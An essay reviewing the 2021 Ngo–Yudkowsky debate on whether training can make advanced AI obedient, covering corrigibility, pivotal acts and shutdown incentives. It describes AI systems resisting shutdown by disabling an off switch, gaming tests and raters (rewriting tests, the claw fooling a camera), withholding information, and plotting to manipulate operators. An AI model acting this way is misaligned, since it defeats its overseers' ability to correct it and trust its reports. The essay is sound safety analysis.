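# Can AI be trained to obey? The 2021 debate between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky

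## What was debated in 2021, and in what terms

In September 2021 Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the chat service Discord about how hard it is to align advanced AI, meaning to make it do what its makers intend. Both expected such AI to come and thought it could be catastrophic, but they disagreed about how much of the danger people could realistically avoid. They spent about twenty minutes of the roughly seven hours on the hope that training could make obedience a lasting goal of a capable AI, but the exchange ended unfinished.

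### The people and the record

Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research organization he had co-founded that studies the risks of advanced AI. Ngo had been a research engineer at DeepMind, the laboratory owned by Google's parent company, and was just joining OpenAI. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* dates his time there from 2021, and a directory profile, The Org's *Richard Ngo*, gives his starting month as September, the month of the debate. By the following March, when Filan (2022) interviewed him for *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he was working on AI governance and forecasting. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, moderated the debate.

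Ngo and Yudkowsky met on 5 September and again on 8 September. Before the second session, Ngo circulated a written summary of the first, and Yudkowsky commented in the margin. Ngo summarized the second session on 10 September, and two days later Soares added long notes restating what he took Yudkowsky to be arguing. MIRI published all of this in November as *Ngo and Yudkowsky on alignment difficulty* (2021), the first part of a series of logs that MIRI's *December 2021 Newsletter* describes as "relatively unedited and raw". The messages are timestamped, so readers can check who wrote what and in reply to which question.

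In a 6 November comment on the published version, Yudkowsky asked people not to summarize the dialogue by announcing his "main" idea or his "key point", and to write instead that he "replied that" such and such. He explained that what he talks about depends on where the other person gets stuck, so a topic can fill hours of conversation without being central to his view. He had already corrected Ngo on this in September. Ngo's draft summary said that Yudkowsky called consequentialism, his word for choosing actions by their predicted results, "the core concept" that people fail to grasp. Yudkowsky changed "the" to "a" and remarked that the list of such concepts seemed endless.

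His other corrections softened claims of impossibility. He replaced "it'll be very hard to" with "I don't currently see how to", and repeatedly inserted "by default". Early in the first session he wrote that his model of intelligence rules out very little. His claims concern what the methods likely to come first would produce in the time people are likely to have. Nothing in the transcript commits him to the view that nobody could ever build an obedient AI.

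### What AI could do at the time

GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before, predicted the next piece of a text. It could write fluent paragraphs but lost coherence over longer stretches. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the folded shape of a protein from its chemical sequence and did nothing else. ChatGPT was more than a year away. So Ngo and Yudkowsky were reasoning from a text predictor and a few highly capable specialized systems to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Ngo described to Filan as AI that performs comparably to humans on a wide range of tasks.

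Ngo took GPT-3 as some evidence that a system can reason without doing much to pursue goals in the world. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 ran on "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns", and he suspected that larger versions of the same design would not reach AGI by themselves.

Both views are based on how engineers train such systems. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, by small amounts that reduce its measured error. Engineers can measure this error only on the training cases. Generalization is how the learned behaviour carries over to cases unlike those. For example, when a person who learned to drive in a small car at home rents a van abroad, some habits transfer better than others.

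A shallow pattern works only near the training cases, while a deep one solves many problems that look different. For example, a pupil who has memorised that 27 times 18 is 486 may be unable to find the area of a floor 27 metres by 18, but one who understands multiplication can. Yudkowsky used almost this example on 5 September, then partly retracted it because Codex, OpenAI's new code-writing model, had shown that the two abilities were closer than he would have liked to say.

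Training can also teach the wrong thing altogether. A child whose parents praise a tidy room may learn to push everything under the bed, because the parents gave praise whenever they saw a clear floor. Yudkowsky uses the term "contextual correlate" for something that accompanied the rewarded behaviour in training and that the learner picked up instead of what the trainer wanted.

### Obedience, rules and results

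In 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether rewarding an AI for instruction-following would make it obedient. Instruction-following means carrying out instructions, whatever the goal behind it, and people can observe and reward it directly. Obedience, in Ngo's sense, is a goal of doing what humans tell the AI to do, which would come from training. Two new workers in a restaurant kitchen might both do everything the head cook tells them, one because he wants to do what the cook says and the other because he wants a good reference. Until the cook has signed the reference, nobody watching can tell them apart. Both follow instructions, but only the first is obedient in Ngo's sense, so a record of good behaviour does not settle the disagreement.

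Obedience is a deontological goal, a goal about how to act, such as following a rule. A referee who aims to apply the offside rule correctly has this kind of goal, while a club owner who aims to win the league has a goal about an outcome. The debaters illustrated a pure outcome goal with the field's stock example, an AI whose goal is for as many paperclips as possible to exist.

The most confusing term in the debate is "consequentialism". Yudkowsky uses it to mean selecting actions or plans by their predicted results, whereas in moral philosophy it names a family of theories on which the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. A commuter who checks the traffic and takes the road that will get her to work by nine is a consequentialist in Yudkowsky's sense, even if she believes that lying is wrong whatever its consequences. When a reader asked about the term in the comments under the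 transcript, the answer was "means-ends reasoning", and someone traced the usage to a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky. His example there was a chimpanzee choosing between two keys, only one of which opens the first of five boxes leading to food. A chimpanzee can learn to work backwards from the food to the right key.

Ngo and Yudkowsky used "consequentialist" differently, though neither meant the moral theory. In his summary of 10 September, Ngo counted a system as consequentialist only if it has problem-solving skills and uses them to choose actions that achieve goals. By that definition, an AI that only wrote out good plans on request would reason about consequences without being a consequentialist. Yudkowsky applied the term to the plan itself, and said it would fit even if a mindless time machine had produced the plan. Alexander (2022), in *Practically-a-book review*, rightly warns readers not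 to confuse the term with the moral theory, but then glosses it as "agent-like", which is closer to Ngo's usage than to Yudkowsky's.

On either usage, an obedient AI could still plan as a consequentialist. Someone who orders it to get a parcel to Leeds by Friday wants it to predict which route will work. The disagreement is over what directs that planning at the highest level.

A system is corrigible if it lets humans correct it, redirect it or shut it down without resisting them or steering their decision. A learner driver in a car with dual controls disobeys her instructor if she ignores his advice about which lane to take, but she is still corrigible as long as she leaves his brake pedal alone and does not talk him out of using it. On 8 September Yudkowsky called corrigibility "unnatural" for systems that are good at optimizing, and much of what people now quote from him about obedience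 is about corrigibility.

### The pivotal act

Nine minutes into the first session, Yudkowsky wrote that in the best case, only a few groups will have AGI for three months to two years. After that, too many others will have it, and some of them will turn its power up far enough to destroy the world. He argued that someone has to use the interval to prevent this. He calls an act that would do so, performed with the first advanced AI, a pivotal act. His stock example is building self-replicating machines of molecular size that melt every GPU, the type of chip on which people train AI. He did not propose actually doing this, but used the example to show how much power he thinks a pivotal act requires.

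Yudkowsky asked whether anyone could keep an AI obedient once it was strong enough for a pivotal act. He remarked that if a rock could save the world, he could build a very safe rock. For him, obedience in an AI that drafts letters would do little to settle the question.

Ngo proposed that the pivotal act might be alignment research itself, done faster than humans can do it. Yudkowsky answered that this would be even more dangerous than having the AI work on nanotechnology, since it would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Later that day Ngo objected that the pivotal-act framing "builds in doom by default", though he agreed to argue within it. On 8 September he suggested two more candidates. The first was to monitor AGI projects well enough that the United States and China could work together without each suspecting the other of secretly racing ahead. The second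 was to find arguments or demonstrations that would frighten world leaders into slowing AI down. Yudkowsky thought that monitoring strong enough to work would be politically unworkable. He classed persuasion that powerful as superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst domain in which to attempt alignment.

Throughout, Ngo mainly had in mind systems just above human level. He wrote on 8 September that he was talking only about AI able to make plans and do research beyond humanity's reach, and that Yudkowsky seemed to be thinking of something significantly more advanced. In his summary two days later, he called the earliest systems above human level "the most relevant" ones. Yudkowsky expected that stage to be short, guessing that less than five years would separate roughly human-level AGI from AGI that destroys the world when someone turns it up. He also thought a pivotal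 act would require an AI noticeably better than any human at nanoengineering.

Much of the disagreement about obedience depends on this difference. Suppose trained obedience holds in an AI somewhat better than the best human researchers but fails in much stronger ones. That could be enough on Ngo's view, because the obedient AI might work out how to align its successors before anyone builds them. Yudkowsky's view implies that the dangerous step would still be to come.

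### Who said what, and when

On 5 September, Yudkowsky asked what people would do with an AI weak enough to be safe. Ngo replied that they would create great wealth and make scientific advances. The discussion of obedience began at 13:52 (log time), when he added that they would also generate a great deal of data that rewards AIs for doing what humans instruct them to do. Yudkowsky was in the middle of a point about self-driving cars and did not respond to this.

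Twenty minutes later Ngo claimed more broadly that something like deontology is a fairly natural way for minds to operate. Yudkowsky replied that if so, bureaucracies and books of regulations would be a lot more efficient than they are. Ngo dropped that phrasing and instead used "obedience", a word from their earlier email discussion. He said a mind with the rough goal of obedience was as plausible as one with the rough goal of making paperclips, and that training that rewarded obedience might make it about as strong a constraint as the human survival instinct.

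Yudkowsky replied within ten minutes, comparing the hope to expecting that evolution, which selected humans for genetic fitness, would have made them want genetic fitness. He said that hard optimization instead produces a desire for contextual correlates of the target. He added that paperclips would be much easier to train than obedience, and returned to the book of regulations to explain why. Ngo agreed that reality is complicated and that consequentialism is valuable for that reason. He apologized for making the deontology claim "far too general", but did not withdraw the narrower claim about obedience. Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, who was reading along, suggested the next day that people like rule-keeping agents because they are easier to trust, and accept some loss of competence in exchange. Ngo agreed.

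At the end of the 5 September session, Yudkowsky suggested that they could resume with why obedience is unnatural compared with paperclips. They never returned to that comparison. Ngo began the next session by suggesting that another topic would be more useful, and they moved on to search and planning. About an hour in, he asked what makes it hard to train a search process with "deontological overrides". Yudkowsky answered by discussing the limits of a superintelligence compared with a time machine. He conceded that this was probably not what Ngo had been asking, and Ngo then asked a different question. The session and Soares's notes contain an argument that strong planning works against corrigibility, which is relevant to obedience, but neither Ngo nor Yudkowsky presented it as the proposed comparison with paperclips.

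The short versions through which many people know the debate leave out almost all of this. MIRI's index of the logs lists pivotal acts, consequentialism and Soares's analogy about lasers as the topics of these sessions, and does not mention obedience. Alexander presents the dispute as one about "tool" AIs, which do a single thing well, and "agent" AIs, which pursue goals. Shah's (2022) numbered outline in the *Alignment Newsletter* also starts from pivotal acts and the plans they require.

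On 26 September, outside the two sessions and not in reply to Ngo, Yudkowsky wrote a comment to Tallinn about how an AI might come to hide its plans. He suspected that training a network against whatever bad thoughts its operators can detect would generalize "quite shallowly". This suspicion matters a good deal for obedience, but only if training an AI to obey resembles training it out of thoughts its operators have detected.

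## Obedience as a goal that training could produce

Ngo made his case for obedience in a few lines of chat, and Ngo and Yudkowsky then discussed it more or less as a single claim. It is easier to assess as four:

1. A mind could have obedience as its rough goal just as easily as it could have making paperclips.
2. People will produce a very large amount of data that rewards AIs for following instructions.
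3. By default, training on data like that would make obedience a constraint about as strong as the human survival instinct.
4. A constraint of that strength sometimes breaks, but it is a good starting point.

Developers have since produced the data. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) calls reinforcement learning from human feedback the cornerstone of aligning recent models. People rate a model's responses, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and training then adjusts the model to produce responses with high predicted ratings. Following instructions is a large part of what the raters reward.

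The comparison with the survival instinct is less reassuring than it may seem because, as Ngo himself pointed out, the instinct does not stop people from smoking, climbing mountains or volunteering for wars. A constraint like that would be a poor guarantee for an AI that nobody could correct any more. But Ngo was thinking of the first systems above human level, where people might still notice a failure in time.

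He also called obedience a "rough goal" in one sentence and a "constraint" in the next, but the two are different. A taxi driver whose goal is to take passengers where they ask has no reason to look for a way around their requests. A driver who wants to earn as much as possible, and keeps to the speed limit only because he has to, has a reason to learn where the speed cameras are. *Corrigibility or DWIM is an attractive primary goal for AGI* (DWIM stands for "do what I mean") bases its case on this difference. The post accepts that it is very hard to give an AI some other goal plus an exception for shutdown commands, but argues that this difficulty does not arise if the AI's primary goal is to do what a person means. Ngo's comparison with survival fits a constraint better than a goal, and the constraint version is harder to defend.

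### The comparison with evolution

Yudkowsky drew a comparison with inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes, including the copies its relatives carry. Humans have hunger, lust, affection for children and fear of death, which tended to go along with fitness in our ancestors' environment, but no instinct to maximize fitness itself. *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?* applies the same comparison to today's models and points out that millions of people choose not to have children because it would interfere with their career or lifestyle.

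The survival instinct is one of these contextual correlates. Evolution favoured staying alive only as far as it led to more copies of the genes, which is why a Pacific salmon can spawn once and die. So Ngo had compared obedience, which trainers would be selecting for, with something evolution produced while selecting for something else. His claim could still hold, because some correlates are very strong. Staying alive helped our ancestors in almost every situation, and their lives were constantly under threat. Obedience could become equally strong if training rewarded it just as consistently and nothing easier to learn earned the same reward.

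Ngo replied that our ancestors could not understand the concept of genetic fitness, or how to achieve it, so it makes sense that evolution did not give them fitness as a direct goal. This is a good reply for a model trained on human language. Such a model first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, including many examples of people giving, following and disobeying instructions. It very probably has some internal representation of following an instruction before it is ever rewarded for doing so. Training can then strengthen this existing concept, which evolution could not do with fitness.

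He could have strengthened the reply with a point from earlier that day. Ngo had described a "genomic bottleneck", and Yudkowsky had agreed: each human has to relearn everything about the world that their parents already knew. Ngo used the point to explain why humans are so good at pursuing goals, but it also limits which desires evolution can instill. A biologist learns about fitness from books, and her genes had no way to attach a desire to an idea she would acquire at twenty. Gradient descent, by contrast, works directly on the network that stores the idea. The bottleneck also weakens the obvious retort that people who understand fitness today still don't want it, as does the fact that the concept is less than two centuries old, which has given evolution almost no time to act on it.

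Yudkowsky admitted that gradient descent works very differently from a search over genes, but he still expected it to produce correlates of the intended goal. Ngo's reply is compatible with this, because a model trained on human text has the concept of obedience but also the concept of pleasing whoever is marking its work. Suppose a user asks a model to repair a program so that it passes its tests. One response fixes the fault, and another rewrites the tests without saying so. A rater who sees only the test report will give both the same mark, and if rewriting the tests is quicker or more reliable, training will favour it.

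Ngo raised this correlate himself, describing it as doing what would make the human give a high rating and "not what the human actually wants". In the 2022 paper, he and his colleagues develop the point, arguing that human feedback rewards a model for appearing harmless and ethical. In one case they describe, human supervisors rewarded an AI for grabbing a ball with a claw, and the AI learned to hold the claw between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to have grasped the ball. They add that a model trained to follow requests would benefit from understanding what people typically want from such systems. That knowledge would help a model that aims only for good ratings as much as an obedient one. Penalties don't clearly separate the two either, since a model penalised when someone catches it misbehaving may learn which misbehaviour goes unnoticed.

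In 2021 Ngo had asked whether Yudkowsky was worried about this correlate in particular or about correlates in general. Yudkowsky did not answer, and his next message was about paperclips. The distinction matters because better-informed raters would help with the first worry but might do nothing for the second. The 2022 paper includes an example with no rater to fool. Researchers rewarded a program for opening boxes in a simple game where each box needed a key. Keys were scarce during training, so collecting them was always useful. When the researchers later made keys plentiful and boxes scarce, the program kept collecting keys it had no use for, even though the reward had been correct throughout. Similarly, a language model rewarded for obeying its user might learn to obey anything phrased as an order, including an order in a web page that the user asked it to summarize. Experiments are needed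 to find out which kind of obedience training actually teaches.

### The book of regulations

Yudkowsky's other objection was that obedience would be much harder to train than a desire for paperclips, even if people could "magically instill" a simple desire that matched the training exactly rather than one that only correlated with it. He explained this by asking why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer.

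Yudkowsky answers that reality is complicated, so even a simple result may take very complicated behaviour, because the right action depends on many details of the situation. Someone who has the goal and can reason about the world works out the action when the situation comes up, but someone writing rules for another person has to work it out in advance for every situation that might come up. He says people write regulations for bureaucrats because they don't trust them to reason honestly about how to reach a goal. Reaching the goal through rules alone would take a "physically unmanageable" number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that".

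Suppose a port authority wants ships to dock undamaged. It could state that goal in one short sentence, but instead it writes a rule for every situation a pilot might meet. If it describes each situation by 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether there is fog, whether the tide is falling and whether a tug is free, it needs 2^20, or 1,048,576, rules. An official who wrote one rule a minute, day and night, would need about two years, and each additional feature would double the work.

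But the calculation gives an upper limit, and real rulebooks are far below it. The rule "in fog, wait outside the harbour" covers half of the million situations. Rules like this fail only when the features interact, for example when a ship waiting in the fog is also on fire.

A neural network also doesn't need to store rules as a table, because it computes every response with the same parameters. Training on a few thousand situations therefore affects what it does in all the others. It may still do the wrong thing in many of them, but the cause would be how it generalizes, not the size of the rulebook.

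The larger limit of the regulations argument is that it applies mainly to rulebooks, while Ngo said his claim was about high-level goals. Before Yudkowsky had given his explanation, Ngo agreed that "you can't just replace consequentialism with deontology". But he didn't see why high-level goals about outcomes should be more natural than high-level goals about how to act. "Do what the harbourmaster tells you" is about as short as "dock the ship undamaged", and a pilot with the first goal can still look at the tide and plan. The argument is strong against an AI that has rules in place of planning, but much weaker against one that plans in order to carry out instructions.

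Obedience gets complicated when two people with authority disagree, or when someone gives an order that she would withdraw if she knew one more fact. An AI that makes paperclips has to decide what counts as a paperclip, which seems easier. That would be some reason to think paperclips are the simpler goal to train, though not the one Yudkowsky gave. He introduced the regulations with "first of all" and said that the rest, which he and Ngo put off, would probably require explaining what underlies surface competencies. Ngo apologized for being "far too general" only in his opening statement about deontology. He had not withdrawn his comparison of obedience with paperclips when they stopped, and neither of them had argued much about it.

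### Does obedience belong with rules or with outcomes?

Some people argue for Ngo's conclusion by reversing the regulations argument. They say that following rules is simpler than reasoning about consequences and that neural networks favour simple solutions, so networks will learn something like rules. *There is no sharp boundary between deontology and consequentialism* rejects this on the grounds that "pick the action with the highest expected utility" is itself a rule, and that a person who sticks to reliable rules of thumb because she knows she is bad at predicting results is reasoning about consequences. Simplicity also depends on who is planning. A system that can devise a hundred-step plan may find a five-step plan as easy as we find a rule of thumb.

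This is a good objection to the argument from simplicity, but it doesn't remove the difference that matters for obedience. Someone who keeps a rule because it usually gives good results will break it when she is confident that doing so would be better, while someone who cares about keeping the rule will not. If breaking the rule never gave better results in training, the two behave identically there, and the trainers cannot tell which one they have.

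Obedience may be neither a fixed rule nor a fixed outcome. One suggestion in later online discussion is that "do what this person means" is a coherent goal whose requirements change with each thing the person says. The reply was that most useful instructions are requests for an outcome. Once an AI has worked out which one, it needs the same ability to get past obstacles as any other AI pursuing that outcome, and this ability is what makes it dangerous. Both points seem right, and they are compatible, since an AI could take its aims from what a person means and still have this ability.

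Much of the later writing in favour of obedience assumes that training can produce it. *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (2025) assumes that people can build AIs that follow the words and intent of instructions, and acknowledges that it does not defend this assumption. The "do what I mean" post likewise sets aside inner alignment, the problem of getting training to instil the goal its designers chose. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* makes the practical case that people can question, correct and stop an instruction-following AI without first having to settle ethics. These are reasons to want obedience, but they are not evidence for or against Ngo's claim about what training would produce.

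### Whether rule-following would be safe

Tallinn's point about trust was also a reason to want AIs that follow rules. He thought deontology had more to do with coordination than with optimization, and that people rightly prefer it in non-human agents too. Yudkowsky had also traced regulations to distrust, but he stressed how much they reduce competence. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes a view close to Tallinn's, arguing that safe instruction-following depends mainly on an AI rejecting options for rogue behaviour, and much less on it sharing our long-term aims.

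In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) doubts that deontological morality would make an AI safe, even if engineers could give it whatever moral principles they liked. Many deontologists hold that the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing equal benefits. But creating a person causes both pain and pleasure, and in a typical life the pleasure may not outweigh the pain by enough. An AI with this principle could conclude that having children is wrong. If it also expected people to use it to create vast numbers of new beings, it might disable humanity first to avoid taking part.

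An obedient AI would not reason like this, because it would do what people asked even when a moral theory forbade it. So the extinction cases count against giving an AI its own moral rules and, if anything, support obedience. Another of D'Alessandro's arguments does apply to obedience. He considers adding absolute constraints to an AI's moral rules, including one to always obey instructions from designated humans. Almost any action carries some risk of breaking such a constraint, so an AI allowed no risk could do almost nothing. Allowing risks below some threshold would let it act, but it would have no way to choose the least bad option when every option is above the threshold. Ngo's constraint avoids this problem because other considerations can outweigh it, as they can the survival instinct. But this means a strong enough reason could also make the AI disobey.

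### What Ngo wrote later

In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, circulated on 25 September 2021, Ngo put most of his probability of catastrophe on AGI trained mainly by open-ended reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks without narrow limits. He thought such AGI was a long way off, since feedback on long-term results in the real world comes slowly. Commenting on the kinds of training Ngo expected to contribute to AGI, Yudkowsky considered only the bounded tasks important and wrote that he shrugged at the "human feedback" part. Human feedback is the obvious way to reward obedience, so he was presumably no more hopeful about rewarding obedience.

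By 2022 Ngo was writing about how such training could go wrong. He and his co-authors count a system as planning towards goals if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to outcomes the system favours. Obedience fits this definition only when restated as an outcome, such as "the instructions have been carried out". An AI with that goal might try to get people to give it easier instructions, whereas an AI that simply wanted to do as it was told would have no reason to.

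*Aligning to Virtues*, a post from early 2026 that is apparently Ngo's, proposes virtues as a different target. Virtues require judgement about the situation in a way that rules and obedience do not. For example, following an instruction from a president might be better or worse than following the same instruction from an ordinary person, and it may matter whether one AI receives it or many do. A commenter objected that anyone able to train virtues robustly could probably train an AI to value humanity directly. The post acknowledges that training for virtues would give AIs more leeway, which makes it harder to tell whether the training has worked.

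## Why an AI good at reaching outcomes might not stay obedient

Yudkowsky had further reasons to doubt that an AI strong enough for a pivotal act would stay under human control, even if training made it want to do what people told it. He gave these reasons piecemeal over both sessions, often while answering other questions, and Soares then restated them in his notes. Ngo objected to every step of the argument. In outline, Yudkowsky argued that the most important tasks require abilities that are also useful for many other goals, and that the danger comes from the plans an AI produces, whatever its motives. In his view, a plan that works does not undermine itself, and whatever gets it past obstacles also gets it past people who interfere.

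### Red cars and blue cars

When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed which abilities come together, Yudkowsky said that a system trained to drive red cars very well could also drive blue ones, because the two tasks have almost everything in common. He thought science, engineering and taking over the world also have more in common than people realize. Evolution selected our ancestors for things like chipping flint handaxes and outwitting each other, and the same brains later built nuclear power plants.

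The analogy is about what an AI can do. Yudkowsky allowed that people might try to align a system so that it could drive red cars but would refuse to drive blue ones. An obedient AI would similarly be able to deceive its operators but unwilling to. This step in the argument therefore implies that people can't make an AI safe by leaving the dangerous skills out of its training, and will have to rely on something like obedience. It does not predict that the AI will disobey.

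Ngo replied that AIs might do superhuman science before they became dangerous agents. He argued that evolution shaped human brains for seeking power and hardly at all for science, whereas engineers can train an AI on science directly. He imagined an AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might reason very well over that time but forget what it was doing after a week or a month, because its training hadn't rewarded long-term memory. Yudkowsky answered with Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he recalled, had trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) but could handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a factor of ten, and Yudkowsky wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of a hundred. An AI trained on three-day experiments could then keep track of its work for about a month if the factor were ten, or most of a year if it were a hundred.

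Ngo and Yudkowsky came close to agreeing about mathematics. Yudkowsky thought an AI might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by memorizing many shallow patterns, without becoming dangerous. He expected science to be harder to do safely, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and devise experiments to test them. Choosing an experiment is a form of planning, since it means searching for a set-up whose results would distinguish between two hypotheses.

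In his write-up later that month, Ngo attributed humans' advantage over chimpanzees to bigger brains, some small adaptations for learning from others, and a rich culture. He doubted that our ancestors had acquired a new kind of thinking. By analogy, he argued, an AI trained only to answer questions would find it hard to act in the world, much as chimpanzees find it hard to do science. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who commented on the draft, found it plausible that predicting the world is much more like influencing it than surviving among chimpanzees is like doing science. This seems right to me, because an AI that can predict the reply to any email it might send needs little more to choose an email that will get a particular reply.

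### The time machine and the hypothetical planner

Ngo also hoped that an AI could be very good at planning without pursuing goals of its own. Yudkowsky replied that the work itself requires consequentialism, or selecting actions by their results, whatever system does it. A cat catches mice in many different surroundings, so something in it must be finding movements that lead to a caught mouse. But no single part of its brain has to do this search. When the cat misses, many parts of its brain change slightly, and over time they come to work together to catch mice.

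Yudkowsky's second example was a faulty time machine that has no brain but produces whatever output will in fact lead to more paperclips. Ngo recognized this as close to the "outcome pump" in one of Yudkowsky's old essays. The machine has no desires, but if killing its programmers would lead to more paperclips, it may produce the output that kills them. Yudkowsky argued that the link between their deaths and the paperclips is a fact about the world, and any strong enough search can find it.

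Ngo then proposed a planner that takes a hypothetical situation and a goal and writes out a plan, but is never given a real situation. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and might be somewhat safer. However, he doubted that gradient descent would produce a system that cared only about hypothetical situations, and he warned that a plan that would kill the operators in a hypothetical situation might kill them in the real one too. Anyone could enter the real situation as if it were hypothetical, which would make the planner dangerous without any change inside it. Soares added that describing a plan is different from carrying it out. Yudkowsky accepted this, but said the difference could be a single line of code.

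The time machine example is a good answer to anyone who thinks a planner must be safe because it has no desires. It is a weaker argument against the idea that AI can be trained to obey. The time machine is dangerous because it selects outputs only by how many paperclips follow. Yudkowsky asked Ngo what criterion the planner would use to select the plans it showed to people. An obedient AI would select plans by whether they do what the person asked, in a way she would accept. If training can produce an AI that uses that criterion, the time machine is a poor model of it.

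### Oranges and apples

Soares explained the next step with a trading example. Suppose a plan is to trade 5 oranges for 2 apples, and then the 2 apples for 4 oranges. Each round loses one orange. Someone who starts with 20 oranges can do this 16 times, ending with 4 oranges and no apples.

The trades fail because no consistent values could justify both. If an apple is worth *a* and an orange *o*, the first trade makes sense only if 2*a* is at least 5*o*, and the second only if 4*o* is at least 2*a*. Together they require 4*o* to be at least 5*o*, which is impossible if oranges are worth anything. A plan that avoids all such losses looks as if it follows consistent preferences. Soares compared this consistency to a laser, in which the light waves are all in step, and said that on Yudkowsky's view a plan works only to the extent that it is consistent in this way.

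Ngo thought Yudkowsky put too much trust in expected utility, a very abstract theory that describes an agent that weighs how much it wants each outcome by how likely the outcome is. When they met again on 14 September, Ngo asked what successful new predictions the theory had made. Yudkowsky replied that it predicts that people want some things more than others and act on what they expect to happen. Ngo found this too obvious to be much evidence for the theory. His complaint doesn't affect the fruit arithmetic, but it is reasonable to ask for more evidence before using the theory to predict what a trained AI will be like.

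Even a perfectly consistent AI could be obedient. Soares acknowledged that the theorems don't determine what a plan will aim for. Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning AI that would learn the way brains do, similarly said in the comments under his essay *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that you can't infer anything about an agent's behaviour from its coherence until you also specify what its preferences are about. An AI that cares more about doing as it is told than about fruit can avoid every losing trade and still stop trading when someone tells it to.

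### The laser and the off switch

The last step threatens human control most directly. Soares wrote that a laser has to refocus in fog and find a way round mirrors to hit a small and distant target. A plan that changes the world in a particular way has to correct for obstacles too. These obstacles include people who shut the AI down or change its aims, and we would want the plan to correct for everything except them. Yudkowsky wrote "GOOD ANALOGY" and said the analogy conveyed why corrigibility conflicts with powerful planning and is not merely a separate property.

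The exception is hard to add. Suppose an AI scores 1 for finishing a task and 0 if someone shuts it down first, and there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will try to. Its expected score is 0.8 if it leaves the off switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch. If its makers give it 2 for being shut down, it has a reason to provoke them into shutting it down. If they give it 1 in both cases, it has no reason to keep the switch working and might let the switch break to save effort. Yudkowsky described a workshop where people spent several days looking for a system that would let humans shut it down without steering them into doing so, and others found a flaw in every proposal.

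The calculation assumes that the AI scores outcomes and that shutdown gets in the way of the one it wants. An AI with obedience as its main goal would not need an exception for shutdown, but it could still go wrong in a less obvious way. Suppose a woman sends it to fetch medicine from a distant town, and it learns on the way that the medicine has arrived by post. If it wants above all to complete the errand, it has a reason not to tell her, whereas an AI that wants to do what she wants done will tell her and turn back. So the laser analogy is a strong argument against adding an off switch to an AI with some other goal, but a weaker one against obedience as Ngo described it.

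Here too, Yudkowsky was describing a default. Soares's notes say Yudkowsky thought people could build AIs with almost any safety property, including a "deferential" one. But he thought the default against corrigibility was strong, and cited the failed workshop proposals as evidence.

### How far early systems could differ from the ideal

Ngo replied that humans are the best planners we know of, and they are very unlike lasers. Their goals, their willingness to conform and the rules they follow vary greatly between cultures. If upbringing can change these traits in people, training might also push the first AIs above human level away from the ideal, in directions their makers choose.

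Yudkowsky called humans "broken things" and warned against expecting their quirks to reappear in AI, even if people try to train for them. He also thought these quirks begin to fade in the ablest people. His example was John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped develop the theory of utility and also thought about politics and his own goals. The example shows that a brilliant scientist can be reflective and have wide interests, but it gives no reason to think that abler people are less likely to keep promises or follow instructions.

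Earlier in the 8 September session, Ngo had asked whether training could shift an AI towards spending 99 per cent of its time on the problem and 1 per cent trying to manipulate the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky replied that an AI designing nanosystems would be lethal if it spent 1 per cent of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. For an AI doing the equivalent of a century of research, 1 per cent is a year. The share would have to be so small that the AI never completed the thought.

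He was right about an AI that is trying to manipulate people, but thinking about manipulation is not always an attempt at it. A bank's security officer may spend much of her week working out how to rob it. An obedient AI might similarly need to consider how a plan could mislead its operators in order to avoid misleading them. Its obedience depends on whether it rejects that option, which a percentage of time doesn't measure. When Ngo later summarized the exchange as a claim that "no training regime" could give the 99 to 1 split, Yudkowsky limited the claim to the first regimes that people will come up with.

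### Shah's assessment

According to Shah's (2022) summary in the *Alignment Newsletter*, Ngo thought an AI could have aims such as deferring to a human user. Shah wrote that Yudkowsky considered such systems possible but hard to build, because these aims tend to weaken the AI's reasoning about consequences.

Shah agreed that high-impact plans need this kind of reasoning and that it is a major source of danger, but he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky. He argued that partial safety measures raise the level of intelligence at which the problem becomes fatal. For example, if an AI only describes plans for people to carry out, a fatal plan has to be complicated enough that those people don't see where it leads. He thought there was a real chance that such measures would keep working until an AI could perform a pivotal act. He also expected some coordination to avoid the riskiest projects.

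The disagreement most relevant to obedience was about what the AI's reasoning would aim at. Shah thought there was a reasonable chance that an AI would end up with a good enough goal without much alignment work. The laser analogy doesn't refute this, because it leaves the target open, but Shah gave no evidence for his view in his short comment. He wished the debate had spent more time on whether an AI that wasn't dangerous could do better alignment research. He expected AI's shallow rules of thumb to deepen gradually, which would give people time to use such systems. He thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change.

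### Would an AI keep its rules as it changed?

An AI that starts out obedient may later modify itself or build a successor. In the comments under *Foom & Doom 2*, a reader named Jeremy argued that some preferences survive this better than others. An AI that wants more human lives has a reason to build a successor that wants the same, but an AI that objects only to being the one who commits murder may have no reason to build a successor that shares its objection. He compared that objection to disgust at picking up insects, because a person who feels it may be happy to hire someone who doesn't.

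Another commenter, Ryan, thought disgust was the wrong comparison. He argued that if an employer asked someone who truly values integrity to build a trustworthy successor, she would either try to or admit that she wouldn't. He also suggested that your future self is a kind of successor. Jeremy agreed that such a person would pass on her values, but said nobody knows how to build values like hers that survive large gains in intelligence. He added that if those values included true obedience, the conclusion was trivial, since obedience would get you anything you could describe.

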